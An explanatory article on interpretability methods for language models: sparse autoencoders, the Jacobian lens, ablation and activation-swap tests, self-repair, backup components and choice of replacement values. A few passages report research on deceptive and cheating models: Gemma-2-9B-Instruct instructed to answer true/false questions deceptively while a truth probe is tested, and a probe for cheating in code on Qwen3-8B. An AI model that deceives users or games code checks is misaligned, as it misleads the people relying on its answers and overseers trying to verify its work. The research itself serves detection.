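# Ablation and activation-swap tests of causal necessity in language models, and how strongly to intervene

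## Features, activations and whether a model uses what it represents

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and much of what it computes never appears in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model that answers "8" has presumably worked out that the animal is a spider, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, can often find such a concept in the model's internal state, but finding it doesn't show that the answer depends on it. To test that, they remove the concept while the model runs, or replace it with another, and see whether the output changes.

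### The residual stream and the logits

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each token occupies a position, and at every position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The value of this vector at one layer and one position is an activation. In the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token, and later layers add more information. Information also moves between positions, but only forwards, so a change at one token can affect only that position and later ones.

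After the last layer, a fixed unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if "8" has a logit of 5 and "6" has a logit of 3, the model gives "8" about 7.4 times the probability of "6" ($e^2$).

### Features and sparse autoencoders

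A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers interpret as representing one concept or property. Real activations have thousands of entries, but in a simplified example with four, an activation might be (3, 1, 0, 2) and the direction for "spider" might be (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which has length 1. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This sum, called the projection, measures how far the activation points in the spider direction. The activation (−4, 3, 5, 1) is nearly twice as long, but its projection is 0 because the terms from its first two entries cancel, so no single entry is enough to determine whether the concept is present.

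*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, argues that networks store concepts this way because it is efficient. On reading "Michael Jordan", a model looks up basketball, Chicago and much else at the token "Jordan", before the text shows which fact it will need. Many later circuits may use "basketball", and the model must also look it up for many other names, so it makes sense for them all to share one direction per layer. This argument makes shared directions likely but not certain, and the review expects exceptions where a single circuit reads what a single other circuit writes.

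None of this tells anyone where the directions are. One way to look for them is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, each $v_i$ is a feature direction of length 1, $f_i(x)$ is a non-negative number measuring how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part that the features do not reproduce. Training penalises both large errors and the use of many features at once. The dictionary has far more features than the activation has entries. Marks and colleagues used SAEs with 64 features per entry in one small model and eight in another. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's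 commercial models.

An SAE could decompose the activation (3, 1, 0, 2) into 1.25 times the spider direction, 2.25 times a feature along (1, 0, 0, 0), and 1.9 times a feature along (0, 0, 0, 1), with an error of 0.1 in the last entry. The SAE's value for spider is 1.25, while the projection was 2.6. Both are correct, but they differ because the spider direction overlaps with (1, 0, 0, 0). The projection counts the overlap in full, while the SAE assigns part of it to the other feature. Anyone who wants to remove "the spider feature" has to decide which amount to subtract.

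Researchers usually label an SAE feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the label may not fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call the features only "potentially interpretable". They assess separately whether features make sense to people, reflect the model's mechanism and have any practical use. A model's own neurons can also serve as features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in MLP blocks, which compute at one position at a time, are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides.

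### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues gets its directions from the model itself, without training a second network. Each direction corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, so it is labelled from the start.

To compute it, one takes a prompt, a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$, and works out what a tiny nudge to the activation there would do further on. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The matrix of these rates of change, one for each pair of entries, is the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over starting positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

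$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts effects on the final residual stream into effects on logits. The row of $W_U J_\ell$ for the token "spider" is the J-lens vector for "spider" at layer $\ell$. For example, if there were only three prompts, and slightly increasing the first entry of the activation raised the later logit of "spider" at rates of 0.9, 0 and 0.3, the first entry of the spider vector would be the average, 0.4. The other entries are calculated the same way. The vector is the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most increases the model's tendency to say "spider" now or later.

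The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with how the concept is used in that particular context. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives another reason to prefer derivatives to an ordinary regression. A regression from middle layers to the last one would capture everything that tends to follow from thinking about basketball, including the conclusions that later layers will draw. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal increase in "basketball", which is too small to trigger further reasoning steps.

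The J-lens and the older regression-style lenses are not entirely distinct. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best least-squares fit to the model's average future state. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the older lenses target the next token, while the J-lens averages over all later positions. One or both of these differences must explain why the J-lens picks out intermediate steps that the fitted lenses miss.

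J-lens vectors largely have the effect their construction implies. In a test on 19 language models, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added the J-lens vectors of 300 words, one at a time, about halfway up the layers. In 18 of the models, the added word rose to the top of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words. For the exception, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth and 98.7% when the vectors were added 73% of the way up.

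They are still approximations. In roughly the first third of the layers the readouts are mostly noise, and Yan and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B the lens's error grows with distance from the output. A concept without a single-token name, such as "prompt injection", appears only in pieces. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* warns that such faults probably do more harm in an intervention than in a reading, because removing a vector that only partly matches the model's own direction leaves some of the concept behind.

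The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. The limit is usually 25 vectors, about as many as Gurnee and colleagues found meaningfully active at one time. A limit is needed because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation. For example, if activations have two entries, the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each sum may use only one vector, then the J-space is three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 4) lies on one of these rays. The activation (3, 1) lies on none of them. Its J-space component is the nearest point on any ray, (3, 0), and the remainder, (0, 1), is its non-J-space component.

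In real models, the J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of activations. It carries abstract content only in the workspace layers, in the middle of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these layers run from about 38% to 92% of the depth.

### Concepts that a model represents and does not use

Researchers often use a linear probe to show that an activation contains a concept. The probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples and classifies each activation by its projection onto that direction. An accurate probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activation, but the model's later layers may not use it.

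J-lens vectors are computed from causal effects averaged over a thousand prompts, so the model may still not use the concept a vector represents on a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in languages such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four. The researchers then swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When the model was asked to name the language, its answer changed to French, and when it was asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence planted in the Spanish text. The experiment used only eight passages, but the split between the two pairs of tasks was nearly complete.

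In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues measured the gap between representation and use for SAE features. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". At layer 20 they used a published probe for truth. Given one true and one false statement, this probe scores the true one higher 98% of the time.

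Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at that layer in two ways. The first ranking used how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's. The second used the gradient, meaning how steeply the difference between the "True" and "False" logits changes with the feature's activation. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features that align best with the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

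The researchers then ablated features by subtracting the contributions of 16 at a time. In each of five runs, they tested 600 statements and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured how much the probe's output changed.

| The 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.399 |
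| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest in direction to the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features closest in direction to the probe moved the probe's reading more than three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. General damage to the model does not explain the difference, since removing the features closest to the probe took away 13.9% of the residual stream's length, against 5.7% for the set that flipped more answers. The model also kept giving a valid "True" or "False" throughout. The gradient features probably had a weak effect because a feature can have a steep gradient and still be near zero on the statements in question, which leaves almost nothing to subtract.

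The top row of the table supports a narrower conclusion than the study's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in that row by finding which ones contribute to the probe's reading on real statements, and these features had the largest effect of all. So a probe can help find features that the model uses, but its direction alone is a poor guide to which they are.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the output. But more than four in five answers stayed the same, even though the direction separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. In a run of 800 statements with the features high in both rankings removed, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. These features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether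 or not the statement is true.

These results come from one model, one layer and one task. The margin was narrower when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, while an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%. An attempt to apply the method to a probe for cheating in code, on Qwen3-8B, failed at an earlier step. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of that probe's signal and the rest was in the error term, so removing SAE features barely changed the probe's outputs on the real activations. This kind of test is therefore of little use for a concept that the SAE mostly fails to capture.

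Two operations test whether a model uses a feature that can be read from its activations. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activation while the model runs, to check whether the behaviour persists. An activation swap replaces the feature's value with that of another feature and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, to check whether the output changes to match the new concept.

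## What it means for a feature to be causally necessary

A feature can be causally necessary in several senses, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others. For example, if subtracting the "spider" feature from the activations makes a model stop answering "8", the feature may be necessary for counting a spider's legs in one sense but not in another.

### Five causal claims

In notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $Y(x)$ is the outcome, such as the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6", when the model runs on a prompt $x$ without intervention. $Y(x \mid do(f := v))$ is the outcome on the same prompt when a researcher sets the feature $f$ to the value $v$ and lets the later layers run as usual. Comparing such outcomes can test five different claims.

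| Claim about $f$ | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The behaviour fails without $f$ | Give $f$ an uninformative value in a run where the behaviour occurs |
| Sufficient | Supplying $f$ brings the behaviour about | Copy $f$'s value into a run where the behaviour does not occur |
| Contributing | $f$ adds to the outcome, even if the behaviour would survive without it | Measure how much the outcome changes, not just whether the behaviour fails |
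| Mediating | An earlier cause affects the outcome through $f$ | Change the earlier cause but hold $f$ at its original value, and see how much of the effect disappears |
| Specific | $f$ matters for this behaviour in particular | Check that ablating $f$ spares other behaviours, and that ablating comparable features spares this one |

Causal necessity is a weaker condition here than necessity is in logic. For example, *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts a set of features as necessary if suppressing it makes a model reason worse in a language with plentiful training data. Performance only has to drop on the tested problems, so the model may well still answer some of them correctly.

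Studying mediation requires distinguishing total from direct effects, a distinction that *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes from causal inference. The total effect of changing a feature is the change in the outcome when later layers can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when everything else in the network keeps its original value. Holding only one later feature fixed shows how much of the effect passes through it. Suppose that replacing "spider" with "ant" moves the logit difference between "8" and "6" from 2 to −2, but only to 1 when a later "eight" feature keeps its original value. Then 3 of the total change of 4 depends on the "eight" feature, and the remaining 1 does not.

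Causal dependence is not always transitive. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an answer may depend on a feature, and the feature on a word in the prompt, without the answer depending on the word.

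### Prompts, outcome measures and replacement values

A claim that a feature is causally necessary is relative to a set of prompts, an outcome measure and the value that replaces the feature's own. Changing any of the three can change the conclusion.

The choice of prompts matters most in experiments that copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between these runs can reveal the parts of the model that treat the two politicians differently, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Those parts may be just as necessary for answering "Germany".

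Whether an ablation shows an effect can depend on the outcome measure. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and its only rival, and another adds 1. The difference is 3, so the right answer has a probability of about 95%. Removing the larger contribution lowers the difference to 1 and the probability to about 73%. The model still gives the right answer, so a researcher who counts correct answers will find no effect, although the feature supplied two thirds of the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit differences for exploratory work for this reason. They point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

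Measuring effects only on the model's final answer can also miss features that matter earlier in the computation. Mueller gives the example of Pythia-70M, a small open model, continuing a numbered list. An earlier study measured effects on the predicted next number and found a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no visible causes. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature's own activation, and found that the model builds the feature from others that detect particular numbers or lists of numbers.

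The replacement value matters because it may still carry the feature's information. If the spider feature has a value of 1.25 on every tested prompt, replacing it with its average over those prompts changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes the feature. A complete claim therefore includes the behavior, the prompts and the replacement value, for example that the spider feature is necessary for the answer "8" to come first on these fifty prompts, as tested by setting the feature to zero.

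### Two toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use two hypothetical circuits to show how easily a test can miss a feature that the model uses. In each circuit, a component C takes two features, A and B, as input and produces the answer. In the AND circuit, C needs both features. For example, a model must detect both "Nobel" and "Peace" to continue with "Prize". In the OR circuit, either feature is enough. For example, two parts of the model may each copy the same name from earlier in the text.

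| Feature A | Feature B | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Right answer | Right answer |
| Absent | Present | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Present | Absent | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Absent | Absent | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

Removing one feature from a good run moves it from the top row to one of the middle rows. In the AND circuit, removing either feature breaks the answer, so the test detects both. In the OR circuit, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though both are active and C reads both.

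The opposite procedure starts with a spoiled run, in which both features are absent, and restores one of them. This moves from the bottom row to one of the same two middle rows. In the OR circuit, restoring either feature brings back the correct answer, so the test finds both. In the AND circuit, the answer stays wrong because the other feature is still missing.

Removing a feature from a good run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the feature is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Restoring it to a spoiled run, or denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Neither result implies the other. The two procedures can produce exactly the same network state and still lead to different conclusions, because they compare that state with different starting points.

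Restoring C to its value from the good run brings back the answer even though A and B are still absent, because A and B already contributed to that value. A successful restoration therefore shows that the restored part carries enough information for the rest of the computation to produce the answer, but it doesn't rule out a role for the earlier parts.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They added a third type, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own amount. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They sorted connections by which test had revealed them (removal, restoration or both), then cut one or two connections leading into the same part of the model. Cutting one AND connection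 did about as much damage as cutting two, while cutting one OR connection did very little. Cutting two ADDER connections did much more damage than cutting one.

The agreement is partly a result of the method, since Chen and colleagues had used similar interventions to sort the connections. A more independent finding is that OR connections came almost entirely from parts that earlier research had found to do the same job, while AND connections tended to come from parts with different jobs. We would expect this pattern if OR circuits are a form of backup.

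### Self-repair

In the OR circuit, C always takes both features as input. Real networks can also undergo self-repair, in which later components change when an earlier one is removed and make up for some of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they calculated how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between positions, with its output on other prompts, and recalculated the direct contributions of the later layers.

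Ablating layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. The late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer down, did so less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The reactions were also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, they accounted for 92% of the variance in how much the later layers' contributions changed.

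Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing on ordinary text when they removed single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) from several families of models. They measured repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token with the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head.

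Some of this repair comes from normalization. Before computing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and everything left has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. Without the head the logit would be 14.5, but if the divisor also shrinks by 2%, the logit is about 14.8. The loss is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair works this way, and they treat the figure as rough.

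Researchers disagree about whether models have dormant backups that switch on when the main part fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models from different families that were judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved those neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they would have on the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later directions contributed at each step.

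For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neuron is halfway between its two values, and −1 when it has the opposite value. Suppose a later direction has $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$. In the normal run it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the verdict. At the halfway point it contributes 1. The contribution rises because the signal that the direction was opposing is gone, but an observer who saw only these two points would think that a backup had become active. Of the 68 directions, 52 had a negative $\gamma$.

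This fits both what McGrath and colleagues saw in the late MLP blocks and *Copy Suppression* (2023), which traces 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name task to two heads that normally suppress the names the model is about to copy. But a straight line between two natural values does not rule out a dormant backup elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and 13 of them showed no reliable connection to the main neurons. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

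On either account, ablating a part can lower the outcome by much less than that part was contributing. Most of this evidence concerns heads, layers and neurons, and it is less clear how far it applies to SAE features or J-lens vectors.

### What a null result leaves open

The model may still be using a feature even if ablating it changes nothing. A second feature may produce the same effect at the same time, as in the OR circuit, or later parts of the model may compensate for the ablation.

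One way to account for suspected backups is to ablate them as well. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the name task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. Removing all three heads reduced this gap by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three together with the eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

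Researchers already knew the eight backups in this case, but they usually don't, and testing every combination of heads soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues instead measure each remaining head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. They also prove that some backups can't be detected from measurements of the intact model alone, because a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part until the main part is removed.

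Removing more of a network also does more general damage, which could account for a large joint effect. To check this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real group in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's output. When they removed these groups instead, the ranking did slightly worse than chance at finding the backups. So the backups mattered because those particular heads had been removed.

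A null result is still some evidence that a model does not use a feature, because repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda note that even if backups restore 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually visible. This is true of a graded measure such as the logit difference, but a count of correct answers may not change at all. The evidence is therefore strongest when a sensitive measure shows no change after the feature is removed, either alone or with its likely backups, and restoring the feature to a spoiled run has no effect. Even then, an unsuspected backup could exist.

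### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about whether two things go together. Questions of intervention are about whether changing one thing changes another. Counterfactual questions are about whether, given what happened in a particular case, the outcome would have been different if one thing had been changed. Evidence from one level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher level.

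Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply these levels to a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows only an association. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that interventional result shows that the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. A counterfactual question is whether a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied.

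Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean something stronger than the evidence supports. They describe these gaps as potential because much depends on how one reads common verbs. For example, a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" refusal may not intend a causal claim.

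Under a counterfactual definition, a feature is necessary on a given input if the output would have been different without it. A typical ablation study instead reports an average over many prompts, which can hide effects on individual prompts. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero. This definition is stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda's usage, in which removing a feature from a good run tests necessity directly.

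Part of this gap is easy to close in a language model, because a researcher can run the network twice on the same prompt, with and without an ablation, and keep everything else identical. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure completely and can set any value in it. They can therefore check whether zeroing a certain activation would have changed a certain answer, and report the result prompt by prompt.

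Researchers must still decide what to hold fixed, which Joshi and colleagues say a counterfactual claim must specify. The measured effect includes self-repair if the later layers can react freely, but not if the researcher freezes them. The same feature may therefore be necessary in the frozen network but unnecessary in the free one. Another difficulty is that the counterfactual concerns a direction in activation space, while people usually want to make claims about concepts.

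Researchers use causal abstraction to try to make claims about concepts precise. They write down a small causal model, for instance one in which the prompt determines an animal and the animal determines a number of legs. They match each variable to some part of the network's activations, then check that changing the variable and changing the matching part lead to the same answer. Setting the animal to "ant" in the small model gives 6, so the corresponding activation swap should make the network answer "6", and the same should hold for other animals. Ablation is a weaker test because it shows what happens when the animal is missing, but not whether the network treats one animal differently from another.

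### From a changed output to a necessary feature

The inference from "the ablation changed the output" to "the feature is necessary" depends on five premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

1. *The ablation removed this feature and nothing else.* Because feature directions overlap and may only partly match the model's own, an ablation can take away too much or too little. Joshi and colleagues add that even a direction that reliably controls a behaviour may mix several concepts.

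2. *The output changed because the feature was missing.* It may have changed because the network was in a state that no prompt could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically in such states. Damage of any kind also tends to level out the logits, which shrinks the difference between the right answer and its rival just as a successful ablation would. The usual check is a matched-norm control, a disturbance of the same size in an unrelated direction. If this does as much harm, the result tells us little about the feature.

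3. *The change amounts to a failure of the behaviour.* If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the model still gives the right answer. The feature contributes to the answer, but the answer does not require it.

4. *The result holds for the prompts that the claim is about.* In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the truth probe's direction was necessary, under that ablation, only for the minority of answers that flipped. Whether the result extends to prompts that nobody has tested is a further question.

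5. *If the behaviour fails without the feature, the feature is part of what distinguishes that behaviour.* Some features are necessary for almost everything. Removing whatever marks a text as English might well stop a model from answering "8", but it would spoil most other answers too, and it would not show how the model counts legs. This is why a claim of necessity usually needs a test of specificity beside it.

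Self-repair can hide an effect, but it is not a sixth objection, because if the behaviour still fails, the repair was not enough to save it. In the AND circuit, both features are necessary and neither produces the answer alone. Even a sound demonstration that a feature is necessary therefore shows only that the behaviour depends on it, and other features may be just as necessary.

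## How ablation removes a feature, and what the result shows

To ablate a feature, a program changes the activation at a chosen layer and runs the later layers on the result. Most of the difficulty is in choosing how to change the activation, because there are several ways to remove a feature and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Projecting out a direction

The most direct method removes everything in the activation that points along the feature's direction. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the direction, the new activation is

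$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

When $v$ has length 1, the denominator is 1, so the fraction is the projection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this operation to remove J-lens vectors.

For example, let $h$ = (3, 1, 5) and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of $h$ on $v$ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so we subtract 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0) from $h$. This leaves (1.44, −1.08, 5), whose projection on $v$ is 0.

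The method assumes that a single direction captures the concept, and that later layers treat a projection of zero as the absence of the concept. The second assumption can fail even if the first holds. For example, if text unrelated to spiders typically has a projection of 1 on the spider direction, zero is an unusual value, and later layers may react to it in unusual ways.

Removing $v$ also changes every feature that overlaps with it. Suppose a second feature has the direction (1, 0, 0). The ablation reduces its projection from 3 to 1.44. If the model now fails at a task, the cause may be the unintended loss of about half of the second feature.

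### Directions that are not at right angles

Overlap causes more trouble when researchers remove several features. Removing (1, 0, 0) as well from (1.44, −1.08, 5) gives (0, −1.08, 5), whose projection on $v$ is −1.08 × 0.8 = −0.864. The first removal had set the first feature to zero, and the second brought it back with the opposite sign.

Changing the order doesn't help. Removing (1, 0, 0) first and $v$ second gives (−0.48, 0.36, 5), which has no component along $v$ but still has one along (1, 0, 0). Measuring both projections on the original activation and subtracting them together is worse, because it subtracts the overlap twice and gives (−1.56, −1.08, 5).

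To bring both projections to zero, one has to remove the directions jointly. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the directions, and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse that takes the overlaps into account), then

$$h' = h - V V^{+} h$$

In the example, this gives (0, 0, 5). The two directions span the plane of the first two entries, so removing both sets those entries to zero. This also removes any third feature in the plane, such as one along (0, 1, 0).

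If features were all at right angles, removing one would leave the projections onto the others unchanged, so the order of removal would not matter. J-lens vectors are not at right angles, so they have to be removed jointly to bring all their projections to zero. Projecting out every J-lens vector would leave a vector of zeros, since enough of them together can reproduce practically any activation. An ablation of the J-space therefore has to pick a few vectors at each position, such as the ten strongest.

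### Subtracting an SAE feature's contribution

An SAE has already divided the activation among its features, so researchers can subtract just the amount assigned to one of them:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i$$

In the earlier four-entry example, the activation was (3, 1, 0, 2) and the SAE gave the spider feature a value of 1.25. Subtracting 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) leaves (2.25, 0, 0, 2). Its projection on the spider direction is 1.35, about half of the original 2.6. In the SAE's decomposition, this remaining 1.35 comes from the overlapping feature along (1, 0, 0). If that decomposition is wrong, some of the spider information is still there.

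This method lets researchers subtract several contributions at once without counting overlap twice. Subtracting the spider contribution and the 2.25 assigned to the feature along (1, 0, 0) brings the first two entries exactly to zero.

A program can remove a feature by encoding the activation with the SAE, setting the feature's value to zero and decoding the result. But this replaces the original activation with an imperfect reconstruction, and the reconstruction error alone may change the output, so it needs separate treatment. In the example, the last entry would fall from 2 to 1.9 even if the program removed no feature.

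Two methods separate the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error from the effect of the feature. One is to add the error back after decoding, which is the same as subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do this when they measure accuracy in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. The other is to compare reconstructions with and without the feature. This isolates the feature, but the model is already running on slightly altered activations. Adding the error back avoids that problem, but it also restores any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture.

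### What to put in the feature's place

Subtracting an SAE feature's contribution from the activation sets the feature's value to zero. Zero is a natural choice because an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so later layers often receive activations without it. It is less natural for an attention head, whose output may never be close to zero in ordinary use.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways in which a replacement value can harm a model. The first is deletion, in which the model loses the information about the prompt that the original value carried. The second, which they call spoofing, is that the new value supplies false information. It may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the activation and produce a state that never occurred in training. An ablation study is normally meant to measure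 deletion, but the model's output reflects both effects.

Researchers compared replacement values on GPT-2 small's name task by ablating attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measuring how far the model's predictions shifted from normal. For each component, they also searched for the constant value that caused the smallest shift. The last column of the table shows the shift from this best constant as a percentage of the shift from each other method, for the median component.

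| Replacement value | What the choice assumes | Damage from the best constant, relative to this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Later layers treat zero as "absent" | 11.1% |
| Mean over the prompts | The average is uninformative and not itself a strange value | 33.0% |
| Value from a random other prompt | A real value from the wrong prompt does not mislead the later layers | 17.7% |
| Value from a matched prompt with different names | The two prompts differ only in what the task depends on | 88.9% |
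| Best constant | Any remaining damage comes from missing information | 100% |

Zero ablation and the best constant delete the same information, because neither replacement value depends on the prompt. For the median component, however, the best constant did only about a ninth as much damage as zero ablation, so the other eight ninths of zero ablation's effect must come from spoofing. Someone who relied on zero ablation could easily conclude that a component was important when the inserted zero had disrupted the model.

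The other choices have weaknesses too. The mean can be a value that the feature never takes. If a feature is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, its mean is 1. A value from a random prompt is realistic in isolation, but it may be inconsistent with the rest of the activation. Matched prompts reduce this inconsistency because they share most of their words, but the shared words can also leave useful information in place. Researchers also have to write matched prompts for each task, and for many ordinary behaviours there is no obvious way to do so.

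Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent to find the best constant. They prove that no replacement that ignores the prompt can cause a lower average loss than this constant. To see why, suppose that the values 0, 1 and 2 cause average losses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. Choosing among them with equal probability causes an average loss of about 0.53. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so random replacement never beats the best fixed value.

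Of all the methods, the best constant also gave the component ranking closest to the one from the matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero and 0.825 for the mean.

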